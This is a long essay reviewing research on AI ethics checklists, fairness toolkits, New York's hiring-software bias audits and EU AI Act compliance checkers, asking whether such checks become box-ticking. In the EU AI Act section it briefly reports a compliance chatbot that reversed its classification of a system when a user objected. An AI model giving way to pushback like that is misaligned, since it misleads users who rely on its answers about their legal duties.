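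The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. These people may have been too optimistic about how their colleagues would receive a checklist. When the study was published, none of the participants had used the finished checklist on a product, and the researchers were still planning pilot studies.

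### The work of adapting the checklist

Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners adapt the checklist to a particular product. They interviewed 13 people from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, adapted the checklist for their own work while thinking aloud, and drew a storyboard of the process. Three had already used this checklist, and a fourth had used Deon, a data-ethics checklist from the company DrivenData. The others had to imagine how they would do it.

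Adapting a checklist took a lot of work. Somebody has to decide which items apply and add whatever is missing. The manager who had used Deon worked on health projects and added rules about protected medical information. This manager's team usually discussed the checklist at the start of a project, sometimes as one session of a half-day meeting. Somebody then has to turn the questions into tasks, assign and prioritize them, and enter them in the project-management software.

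Turning a checklist's questions into tasks can be the hardest part of using it. A policy adviser loved the item about who gains and loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the recruitment software, the team might interview recruiters and rejected applicants about who can overrule a ranking. Someone has to think of such a task and find time for it before the item leads to more than discussion.

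Researchers call this kind of planning, coordinating and persuading "articulation work", and Madaio et al. found that colleagues and employers undervalued it. An employer who undervalues this work may schedule time to complete a checklist but none to adapt it. The team will then probably use the list as it stands, including items that make no sense for its product, and people who have to answer irrelevant questions may stop taking the relevant ones seriously.

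It was also unclear who was responsible for the work. Participants mostly expected product or project managers to do it, because those managers already handled compliance, but one consultant called it "a gray zone" with no clear owner. A product manager who had used the checklist wanted a trained adviser to read each team's answers and point out what it had missed. Without someone qualified to judge the answers, even well-meaning people can easily complete a checklist badly. The manager also did not know who had the final say on stopping a project.

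Adapting a list can also narrow it. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that modified a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The modified version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the new dataset, so the team was not prompted to record that information. This is a small example of the claim about attention, although a team with no template might have documented even less.

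The manager who had used Deon thought a checklist worked for people who discussed ethics in good faith, but feared that if a compliance officer imposed it on every project, "people just do it as busywork". That fear was a prediction about a hypothetical case, but the manager also described a benefit from experience. Early in a project, the team would discuss whether its model should use information about race or gender, which may be necessary for measuring unequal effects. When someone raised the question again months later, the team could return to its earlier reasoning instead of starting again.

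A data scientist who had used the fairness checklist called it a way "to sensitize people" to the subject. The consultant thought that people who had worked through such a template several times would remain aware of it afterwards. Buwert fears the opposite, that people who rely on a code get too little practice in thinking for themselves. Both could be right, because a team that argues about which items to keep is practising ethical judgement, but one given a finished list and a deadline may not be.

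All of this comes from what people told the researchers, who did not watch any team adapt the checklist at work. They called for observational studies. In a later review, Deng and colleagues write that the researchers observed practitioners customising checklist items and fitting them into their existing work. That is too strong, because ten of the 13 participants had never used this checklist.

### When a toolkit produces the numbers

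Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure how a model treats different groups and sometimes adjust the model. Unlike checklists, they produce numbers, which can look like a verdict. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn and colleagues studied how developers use these toolkits. According to Deng and colleagues, Balayn's team found that many practitioners applied every available metric without understanding what each one meant or whether it suited the case, then tried to justify the model's fairness with the metrics they had picked.

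A simple example shows how this can go wrong. One common metric, disparate impact, compares how often a model selects people from each group:

disparate impact = share of women selected / share of men selected

Another, equal opportunity, compares the share of qualified people that the model selects in each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the company's records list 50 of the men and 25 of the women as qualified. The model selects 40 qualified men, 20 qualified women and nobody else.

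The model gets a perfect score on equal opportunity because it selects 80% of the qualified people in both groups. Its disparate impact score is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5, which means that a woman who applies is half as likely as a man to be selected. A developer who runs both metrics can report only the better score. Which metric matters more depends partly on why the records classify so few women as qualified, and no toolkit can determine that from the model's predictions. If the records reflect years of biased promotions, the equal-opportunity score doesn't capture that bias.

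The metrics in a toolkit may also influence which harms developers address. Deng and colleagues report that standard fairness packages suit models that classify people or things. Teams building chatbots have had trouble using existing toolkits to assess emotional manipulation, an inappropriate tone or invented answers. A team that treats the toolkit's output as its ethics assessment would assess only the harms the toolkit measures. This is one of the more plausible ways a tool could narrow attention, because a harm without a number is easy to leave out of a report.

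However, the misuse that Balayn and colleagues found may have more to do with ignorance than with toolkits. Deng and colleagues cite several interview studies in which practitioners who wanted to use the tools did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. In another study, from 2022, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because other details, such as membership of a women's sports club, can reveal a person's sex. People with such misunderstandings would probably have assessed fairness badly without a toolkit too. In more recent studies, practitioners praised toolkits for sparing them from building every test from scratch, so some teams may measure fairness only because the software makes it easy.

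### An ethics toolkit in a city organisation

*Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of a team using an ethics tool over several months, which the checklist studies lack. A large European city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data and developed a toolkit to help its staff follow it. In autumn 2023, one of the researchers joined a team in the city's innovation department as a designer, spending five weeks there in person and attending online meetings for about three months in all. The study draws on 13 interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions.

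The toolkit is a four-step workshop laid out on a poster the size of a tablecloth. The team first agrees on what its project is for and whom it should help. It then works through questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project. Next, it scores itself on each value and lists the risks where it scores low. Finally, it chooses remedies and writes a brief, which members can cut off the poster and hang by their desks. One member becomes the "Ethics Owner" and keeps the process going.

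A complacent team could easily have given itself high scores, hung up the brief and moved on. This one became more worried. It had developed a computer-vision model to measure how much of each pavement was free of obstacles, so that people who use wheelchairs could find passable routes. Having built the model, the team realised that it could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots. Officials might use it to fine residents without making any street easier to use. "We were so well meaning, so well-intentioned," said Paul, an AI specialist on the team, before wondering whether they should have done it at all. (The researchers changed everyone's names.)

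This team's members knew that they were helping disabled people, but they still examined their own project for other harms. They put extra effort into making the potential for misuse known so that the city could prevent it. If good work on accessibility made people feel entitled to ignore surveillance, this team should have been a likely place to see it.

The team had similar doubts about a route-planning app for people with limited mobility. Nadine, the data scientist who served as Ethics Owner, feared that the app might relieve other departments of pressure to fix the streets. This would be substitution on a larger scale, with the city offering an app instead of becoming more accessible itself. The team decided to collect data on obstacles and share it with officials, and to say plainly that the first version would not help everyone.

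The study cannot establish that the toolkit caused this concern. Paul had long pushed for more accessibility projects, and the researchers concentrated on this team because it was committed to using the toolkit. They had no similar team without a toolkit for comparison. The toolkit also covers several values, so the case does not show how people behave when their only requirement is a narrow standard such as WCAG. It does show that a team can follow a structured ethics procedure without feeling that its work on ethics is finished.

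The toolkit caused a different problem, which Rattay and colleagues call moral stress. This is a psychological term for the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. Team members repeatedly asked the visiting researcher what they were doing wrong, though by most standards they were doing unusually well.

Much of the burden fell on Nadine. The team planned its work from a backlog, a list of waiting tasks, and did sizeable work only if it was on that list. After each workshop, she turned the team's ideas into tasks and had to judge what each idea required. When the team decided to consider a user with more complicated accessibility needs, she added that the task should involve a designer, because she worried someone would otherwise forget. Colleagues valued this work and supported her, but she disliked the title of Ethics Owner, saying, "It is just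 too much on my shoulder."

The workshops also made the limits of the team's job less clear. The city's legal staff checked compliance with regulations, but technical staff were now noticing plans that were probably legal but seemed wrong to them, and which they had no authority to stop. When senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, the team kept asking whom it was for and why the city needed it. Johan, the project manager, said such decisions were "a sort of political choice" that a manager had to approve.

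The city team showed ethical sensitivity in that it was good at recognising problems and understanding them in their setting, but it often lacked the power to act on its judgement. It kept its concerns and suffered for it. John, the designer who found that a recruitment site could read unsent messages, was in a similar position, but he used the limits of his contract as a reason to drop the matter.

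Moral stress is nearly the opposite of complacency, yet it could lead to the same result. Research on nurses links unrelieved moral stress to avoiding situations that raise moral questions, and even to leaving the profession. Rattay and colleagues note that teams overwhelmed by the questions from a workshop might abandon the toolkit. If a team stopped holding workshops, an outsider could not tell whether its members were satisfied or worn out. A manager would need to know, because reminding people of what they had not yet considered might help a satisfied team but would make an exhausted one feel worse.

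### From improvisation to routine

These studies are a small part of the research. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, which they gathered by starting with 45 papers they already knew, searching academic databases, and following citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies that involved practitioners directly, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. Their search covered work up to August 2025, and the earliest papers they found were from 2019.

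The main reported change is that work on responsible AI has become more routine. In most of the early studies, as in Madaio and colleagues' 2020 study, many practitioners said they had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often responding to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established procedures, specialised jobs and regular use of toolkits. A 2024 study found companies turning voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards people's performance targets.

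Some of the hopes from 2020 have therefore partly come true, as many companies now officially assign staff and time to fairness work. Critics could reply that this also creates the conditions they worry about, since more people now have a form to complete and a reason to rush it. Early practitioners often had no procedure that could have given them false confidence.

The size of the change is uncertain, because the review mostly compares different people in different studies. Some later studies recruited specialists in AI fairness, who would naturally describe more organised work than the general developers in earlier ones. Better evidence comes from a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people in general had begun to treat AI ethics as more important, but this change in attitude doesn't show that companies handle it any better.

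The old problems have also persisted. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. More than 100 describe guidelines or tools that are too abstract for the product at hand. Teams often have to fit their assessments into schedules set by the people building the product, which leaves time for only a superficial check.

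Deng and colleagues connect these shortages with the fear of box-ticking. In several studies, practitioners worried that their procedures might become "check-the-box" exercises because they lacked the resources to do them properly. Others said that documentation had become just a compliance task, or that fairness tests were largely for show. This supports the rival explanation that people neglect wider issues because they are short of time. If that explanation is right, rushed checklists are a result of the time shortage, and removing them would not give anyone more time to think.

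Companies may still benefit from appearing careful. A few studies covered finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already applied. Employers there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out. This resembles symbolic compliance as Edelman described it, and Deng and colleagues suspect the same pattern is emerging in responsible AI more widely. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of relying on rigid templates or a single assessment.

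The review offers more evidence about practitioners' views than about the effects of checklists. Of the studies it covers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. The review includes Boyd's comparison of engineers with and without a datasheet, the kind of test that would help settle the dispute.

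The reviewers have also all published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and they include Balayn and two of the researchers behind the fairness checklist. They know the field in detail, but they may also be more inclined to see its tools as worth improving. They acknowledge that only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and that researchers have paid little attention to lawyers, buyers and senior executives, who often decide what happens after a team has completed its checklist.

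Generative AI is another large gap, since most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that predict an outcome or sort cases into categories. With those models, a team can at least compare error rates between groups. A chatbot's output is open-ended, and practitioners in recent studies have struggled to define a fair answer or identify which groups it might affect. They often build on another company's model without access to the data behind it, so they may be unable to answer some of the checklist's questions about data, however much time they have.

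## What do completed forms and audits show about the care behind them?

Completed checklists give researchers a record that does not depend on what people remember or choose to tell an interviewer. Two large sets of records are now public: forms that AI researchers submitted with their papers, and bias audits that employers and software vendors published under a New York City law on hiring software. Both contain signs of carelessness. They are weaker evidence that checklists replaced wider ethical work, because they do not cover what people did about issues outside the checklist.

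### Forms from a research conference

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is a leading conference for research on language technology. Authors who submit a paper complete a responsible-research checklist from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2025 the organisers published the forms for accepted papers. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 of these forms, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second track for papers that usually make a narrower contribution. Each form has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 responses.

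Five of the questions are "parents" and the other 18 are their "children". One parent question is whether the researchers used human annotators (people who label data) or studied human subjects. Its five children cover instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and the participants' backgrounds. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A". If they answer "no" to a parent, they should answer "no" or "N/A" to all its children. If they answer "yes" to a parent, they must cite a section of the paper for every child they answer with "yes" and explain every "no". The two questions on the work's limitations and potential risks are compulsory for every paper.

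Jinnath and Zhao used an AI model to read the forms, then checked 2,911 entries by hand and found three errors. Their counts of ticked boxes are therefore reliable, but it is harder to say what the ticks mean.

Authors had to explain a "no" in 2,074 cases on the main-track forms. They left the box empty in 213 cases and wrote ten words or fewer in 721. Jinnath and Zhao counted both as failures, about 45% of the total (they give 44.9%), and their abstract calls these explanations "poor or bad-faith". However, they judged the explanations only by word count. One they quote as an example, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail even though it answers the question, while a long evasive answer would pass. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a ten-word explanation could be adequate. Only the empty boxes, about 10% of the total, are clear failures.

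On some forms, authors contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of its sub-questions. For instance, they said that they had no human participants and then that an ethics board had approved their work with participants. The number of such forms is uncertain. The abstract gives 6% of all checklists, but the body of the paper gives 281 of the 1,809 main-track forms (15.5%) and 18.1% of those from Findings.

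Of the 281 forms, 171 had a contradiction in the questions about "scientific artifacts", meaning code, datasets and models. Carelessness may not explain all of these. An author who had only borrowed a dataset might not have thought of it as an artifact, answered "no" to the parent question, and then answered truthfully about the dataset's licence. Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the child questions once an author declines the parent, which would remove every contradiction without making any author more careful.

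Their most striking result is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", so an author who answered "no" may still think there are risks that the paper doesn't discuss. Jinnath and Zhao also report only 223 "no" answers, or about 12% of main-track papers, so most of the 53% seem to have answered "N/A". That answer could be a dismissal, or it could be reasonable for a theoretical paper with no obvious use.

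### Does "surface compliance" describe these answers?

Jinnath and Zhao call the 53% evidence of "surface compliance", a phrase that recalls Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance. But authors who answer "no" or "N/A" are not pretending to have discussed risks. Surface compliance would appear among the "yes" answers, when an author cites a section that does not address the question.

Jinnath and Zhao noticed that authors who said they had discussed risks sometimes cited a limitations section that covered only technical details. The researchers did not count these cases and left a full comparison of the "yes" answers with the cited text for future work.

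The researchers did measure how often authors cited the same sections, by dividing the number of references on a form by the number of different sections cited. Twelve references to four sections would give a score of 3. The median was 2.25, and 132 forms scored above 4, which the researchers considered a problem because reviewers would struggle to verify the answers. But repetition is weak evidence of carelessness, because a conference paper has only a handful of sections, and authors may properly cite the one on experimental setup for several questions.

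Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducing their experiments than to those about risks, privacy or human participants. But a paper on experiments has to describe them anyway, and many papers involve no human participants, so "N/A" is the right answer to questions about participants. The gap therefore doesn't show that reproducibility had become the one value researchers cared about, as critics of checklists might conclude. The question about protecting personal data had the highest share of "N/A" answers. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that researchers who use public datasets may feel that data ethics has no place in their paper. Some may also assume that whoever made the dataset handled privacy, much as teams at Moharana and colleagues' company left accessibility to others.

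The forms cannot show that the checklist caused any carelessness, because every author that year had to complete one. A conference could learn more by giving the form to a random half of its authors, then asking readers to judge how well each paper dealt with risks without telling them which authors had received the form.

Research authors complete the form for one paper and its reviewers, whereas a product team may return to its checklist for years and can change or withdraw its product. If managers use the answers to decide whether to release a product, the team may take more care, or it may have more reason to hide a problem.

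### The reward for answering "yes"

Conference acceptance matters to researchers' careers, so they have a reason to give whatever answers they think reviewers like. Jinnath and Zhao cite *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) by Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge, which examined 10,405 anonymous submissions that came with a previous checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Some authors had answered "yes" to every question, or "no" to every question.

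Careful researchers probably write better papers and also report more of what the checklist covers, so the higher acceptance rates don't prove that reviewers rewarded the "yes" answers. But authors who hear about the result may still decide that answering "yes" improves their chances.

The current form also makes "yes" the easier answer. An author whose paper has one vague sentence about misuse in its final section can answer "yes" and type the section number, or answer "no" and write an explanation that might attract a reviewer's attention. Jinnath and Zhao want reviewers to look harder at papers that do not discuss risks. This would give authors a stronger reason to write a proper discussion, but also a stronger reason to answer "yes" without one.

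The 2025 forms suggest that the temptation to answer "yes" has limits. Jinnath and Zhao believe that authors knew their forms would become public, yet only 57.8% of main-track answers were "yes", and more than half the papers gave an answer other than "yes" on risks. Many authors apparently either answered honestly or saw no advantage in a "yes".

AI tools can now draft the answers. ConfReady, which Michael Galarnyk and colleagues presented in 2025, finds relevant passages in a paper and uses a language model to draft responses to the checklist. A conscientious author might notice from the draft that the paper doesn't address consent and fix the omission, while a hurried one could submit the draft unread. Either way, the form would probably have no empty boxes and few contradictions, and its explanations could easily exceed ten words. It would then pass the tests that Jinnath and Zhao applied.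 As such tools spread, a complete and consistent form will become weaker evidence that anybody thought about the questions.

### What a New York bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the software. Publishing unfavourable results is risky for employers because job applicants can use them in court.

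The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a close relative of the disparate impact score in fairness toolkits. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

American regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has met the city's audit requirement, though it may be breaking other anti-discrimination laws. The AI fairness checklist at least included an instruction for teams to decide how large a gap they would accept.

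Some software scores applicants without selecting any of them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The auditor can miss this gap because the audit does not have to use the employer's real cut-off.

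The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. It leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying, according to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Software that gives low marks to applicants who stammer in a recorded interview could therefore get excellent audit results. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiian, other Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

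Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits from 44 reports they had found by November 2024. Nearly all the audits covered only the groups that the law requires. This fits the critics' view that people attend to what is on the list, but cost would explain it equally well. Without the law, many of these companies might have published no figures.

The figures themselves are often incomplete. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

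lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. That ratio could change if there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the software selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could test might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of those ratios would be below 0.8.

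Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few past applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. An employer can also rely on results pooled from other companies that use the same software, even if little or none of the data comes from its own applicants.

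Companies sometimes claimed much more than such audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These statements support part of the charge about reputation, that companies use a narrow check to make a broad claim. The rest of the charge is untested because nobody measured whether applicants believed the claims or whether the companies paid less attention to disability because of them.

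### Few audits, and little checking

Most employers in the first large survey had not posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

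The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have posted an audit that the students did not find. The law also applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 firms that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its software for New York jobs in order to comply.

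Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. These findings are consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove it.

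Unfavourable figures are more common in the larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of published audits. But an audit that covers many small groups can easily contain one low ratio by chance, and companies with the worst results may still have published nothing. A published audit is therefore a poor guide to how much an employer cares about fairness. An employer that posts a low ratio may take the problem more seriously than one that decides the law does not apply to it.

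The city did little to tell these employers apart. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review, by the New York State Comptroller, who checks the work of public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible agency had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

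The agency's inspectors had a checklist of sorts, a formal "Enforcement Workbook", but they did not use it or consult the city's technology office. The Comptroller blamed the poor reviews on the failure to follow procedure. This supports the defenders of checklists, because the inspectors might have caught more of the problems if they had used the workbook. The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

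Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff, and algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to identify any automated hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits with fewer errors, but employers would not have to examine disability unless the city changed the law.

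### Automated answers about the EU AI Act

In Europe, a company may have to work out which duties apply before it can complete any form. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, and requires little of most others. Free online tools are meant to tell companies which rules apply to them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 of these tools from an initial 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material. The researchers completed each questionnaire for six imaginary AI systems, including software that ranks CVs and an email spam filter, and collected the 48 resulting reports.

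They also recorded which parts of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

| Subject | Articles | Tools that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses and high-risk classification | 5 and 6 | 10 each |
| Openness with the public, such as disclosing a chatbot | 50 | 9 |
| General duties of providers (the makers of a system) | 16 | 6 |
| Duties of deployers (organisations that use a system) | 26 | 5 |
| Risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | 9 to 15 | 4 or 5 each |
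| Assessing effects on fundamental rights, and registration | 27 and 49 | 3 each |

Most of the tools can help a company find its risk category, but fewer cover the work that follows. A few questions can be enough to classify a system, but judging how well a company manages its data requires evidence about its datasets and staff. Some of the tools are presented only as classification aids.

Several of the tools misclassified systems. The Act bans certain police uses of software that identifies people in public places in real time, for instance by their faces. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, so a private company could continue only by giving an inaccurate answer. A chatbot running on the AI model GPT-4o wrongly classified one system as prohibited, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly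 told a user that a system was prohibited, then changed its answer when the user objected. A user who disliked a correct answer might be able to change it the same way.

None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues did not calculate an error rate, because the right legal answer often depends on details that their scenarios did not specify.

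They warn that the tools may create "a false sense of compliance". This is plausible, but they studied the tools, not the people who use them. Some features of the reports should make false confidence less likely. Six of the eight questionnaires came with a disclaimer, and on average about 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may". The reports were less useful as guides to action. Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not give a practical step. The policy adviser made the same complaint about the fairness checklist, expecting colleagues to ask what they should do about one of its items.

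Companies should also check the dates in any guide to the Act. Tao and colleagues give the original date of 2 August 2026 for most of its remaining duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A company that makes recruitment software needs the amended text of the law rather than an older summary.

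Article 16 of the EU AI Act lists twelve obligations for providers of high-risk systems. The last is to make the system meet the accessibility requirements of the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act. The others include quality management, record-keeping and correcting a system that breaks the rules. A provider that met only the accessibility requirement would not comply with the AI Act, so the law gives no support to the idea that one value is enough. Tao and colleagues counted compliance tools' coverage by article, so a tool that mentions Article 16 might not mention accessibility.

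For disabled applicants, the accessibility duty would solve only part of the problem that New York's audits leave out. It should let applicants who use a screen reader complete an online interview, but the Act's separate rules on data and accuracy govern how the software scores their answers.

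## What happens to decisions made before and after the checked step?

A disabled applicant who can complete an online job application may still lose out when software scores it. An accessibility check covers the form and a bias audit covers the scores, but neither covers every decision. Upstream decisions, such as what the software should predict, come before the step that a check covers, and downstream decisions, such as what to do with the applicants the software rejects, come after it. A team can therefore carry out a check honestly and carefully and still release a product that harms people, because the harm began with a decision the check didn't cover.

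### A hiring portal that passes its checks

Suppose a company uses bought-in software to screen applicants for office jobs. Its portal conforms to WCAG at level AA. One thousand people apply, 500 men and 500 women, and 100 of them are disabled. The model passes 160 of the men and 155 of the women on to a recruiter. The impact ratio, the main figure in New York's bias audits, is

(155 / 500) / (160 / 500) = 0.31 / 0.32 = 0.97

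An auditor who compares the sexes finds no problem. But the 315 people who passed include only 15 of the 100 disabled applicants, compared with 300 of the other 900:

(15 / 100) / (300 / 900) = 0.15 / 0.333 = 0.45

This ratio is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Nobody computes it, since even the audits required by New York's law leave out disability. If disabled applicants had passed at the same rate as everyone else, about 33 of them would have reached the recruiter instead of 15.

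The problem began when the software's developers chose to treat long, unbroken employment as a sign of a promising applicant. Disabled people may have gaps in their careers because of illness, or because an employer refused to adapt a job. The model can therefore score them lower even if it has no information about their disability. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) makes the same point about hiring software in general.

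The company's later decision to send rejections automatically made things worse, because no recruiter notices that a well-qualified bookkeeper spent a year recovering from surgery. If recruiters had read the rejected applications and restored 12 of the 85 disabled applicants among them, and nobody else, the ratio would have risen to 0.81. An obvious reason to skip this review is that reading all 685 rejected applications at five minutes each would take about 57 hours.

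| Step | Decision | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a good applicant | Reward unbroken employment | None |
| Building the portal | Follow WCAG AA | Accessibility test, passed |
| Scoring applicants | Pass 315 of 1,000 | Comparison of men and women, ratio 0.97 |
| Handling rejections | Send them automatically | None |

The accessibility check did not cause this harm, and without it some of the 100 might have been unable to apply. It would have contributed only if someone took the accessible portal as proof that the company had dealt with disability, and so never asked about the scores. That would be an easy mistake to make, but the example cannot show how often real companies make it.

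### How a business goal becomes a prediction

Researchers call the earliest of these steps problem formulation, which means turning a practical aim into something a model can predict. A bank that wants creditworthy borrowers, for example, might predict who will miss a loan payment. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem formulation into three choices: the outcome to predict, the information to use, and the range of cases the predictions cover.

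An employer that wants to hire "good" salespeople has a similar problem, because no database records who is good. It has sales figures, so it may decide to predict those instead. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, explain how such a choice can produce unfair results. The outcome may be more common in one group than another, or harder to predict for some groups with the data available. The records may also measure it badly for certain people, as when arrest data are used to measure crime.

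Bad records are especially hard to detect afterwards because developers usually test a model against the same kind of records it learned from. If managers used to give low ratings to staff with career gaps, a hiring model that copied their ratings would look accurate.

One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business for six months in 2017 to find out how a company makes these choices. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes, and uses invented names. It follows a project at CarCorp, a subsidiary that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers. The trade calls these people "leads", and CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

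Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer was likely to finance the purchase, which suggested a model that matched each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too little data.

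CarCorp had credit scores, in rough ranges, for about a tenth of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The team therefore tried to predict who scored above 500. This failed too, partly because one of the ranges ran from 476 to 525, which included people on both sides of the line. On that range the models did little better than chance. The team tried free public data, decided against paying for more, and halted the project two months later.

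The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would also have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook, but those below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. The staff never openly debated the question, and moved from one version to the other because of the data they had and the cost of getting more.

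A fairness test of the finished model could have compared its errors for men and women, but it would have left the cut-off of 500 unexamined. This supports the critics' view that a check on the model can miss the most important choice. However, the study mentions no ethics checklist that could have made CarCorp's staff feel they had finished, and data and money explain what they did, so it does not support the claim that checks cause the neglect. The study describes only one project in detail, and that project failed, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

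Some teams in more recent studies consider fairness while still framing the problem. The health-project team with the Deon checklist and the European city team with its toolkit both raised fairness questions early, so structured ethics tools can prompt discussion before the model is finished. Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners have begun to consult people outside their teams, such as end users and experts in the field, though often with difficulty. A vendor that consulted disabled job-seekers before deciding what its software should reward would probably hear about career gaps.

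Early discussion of this kind may still be rare. Deng and colleagues call on researchers to move beyond isolated tools that mainly assess a model's output, which suggests that much of the effort still goes into such tools.

### The framing trap

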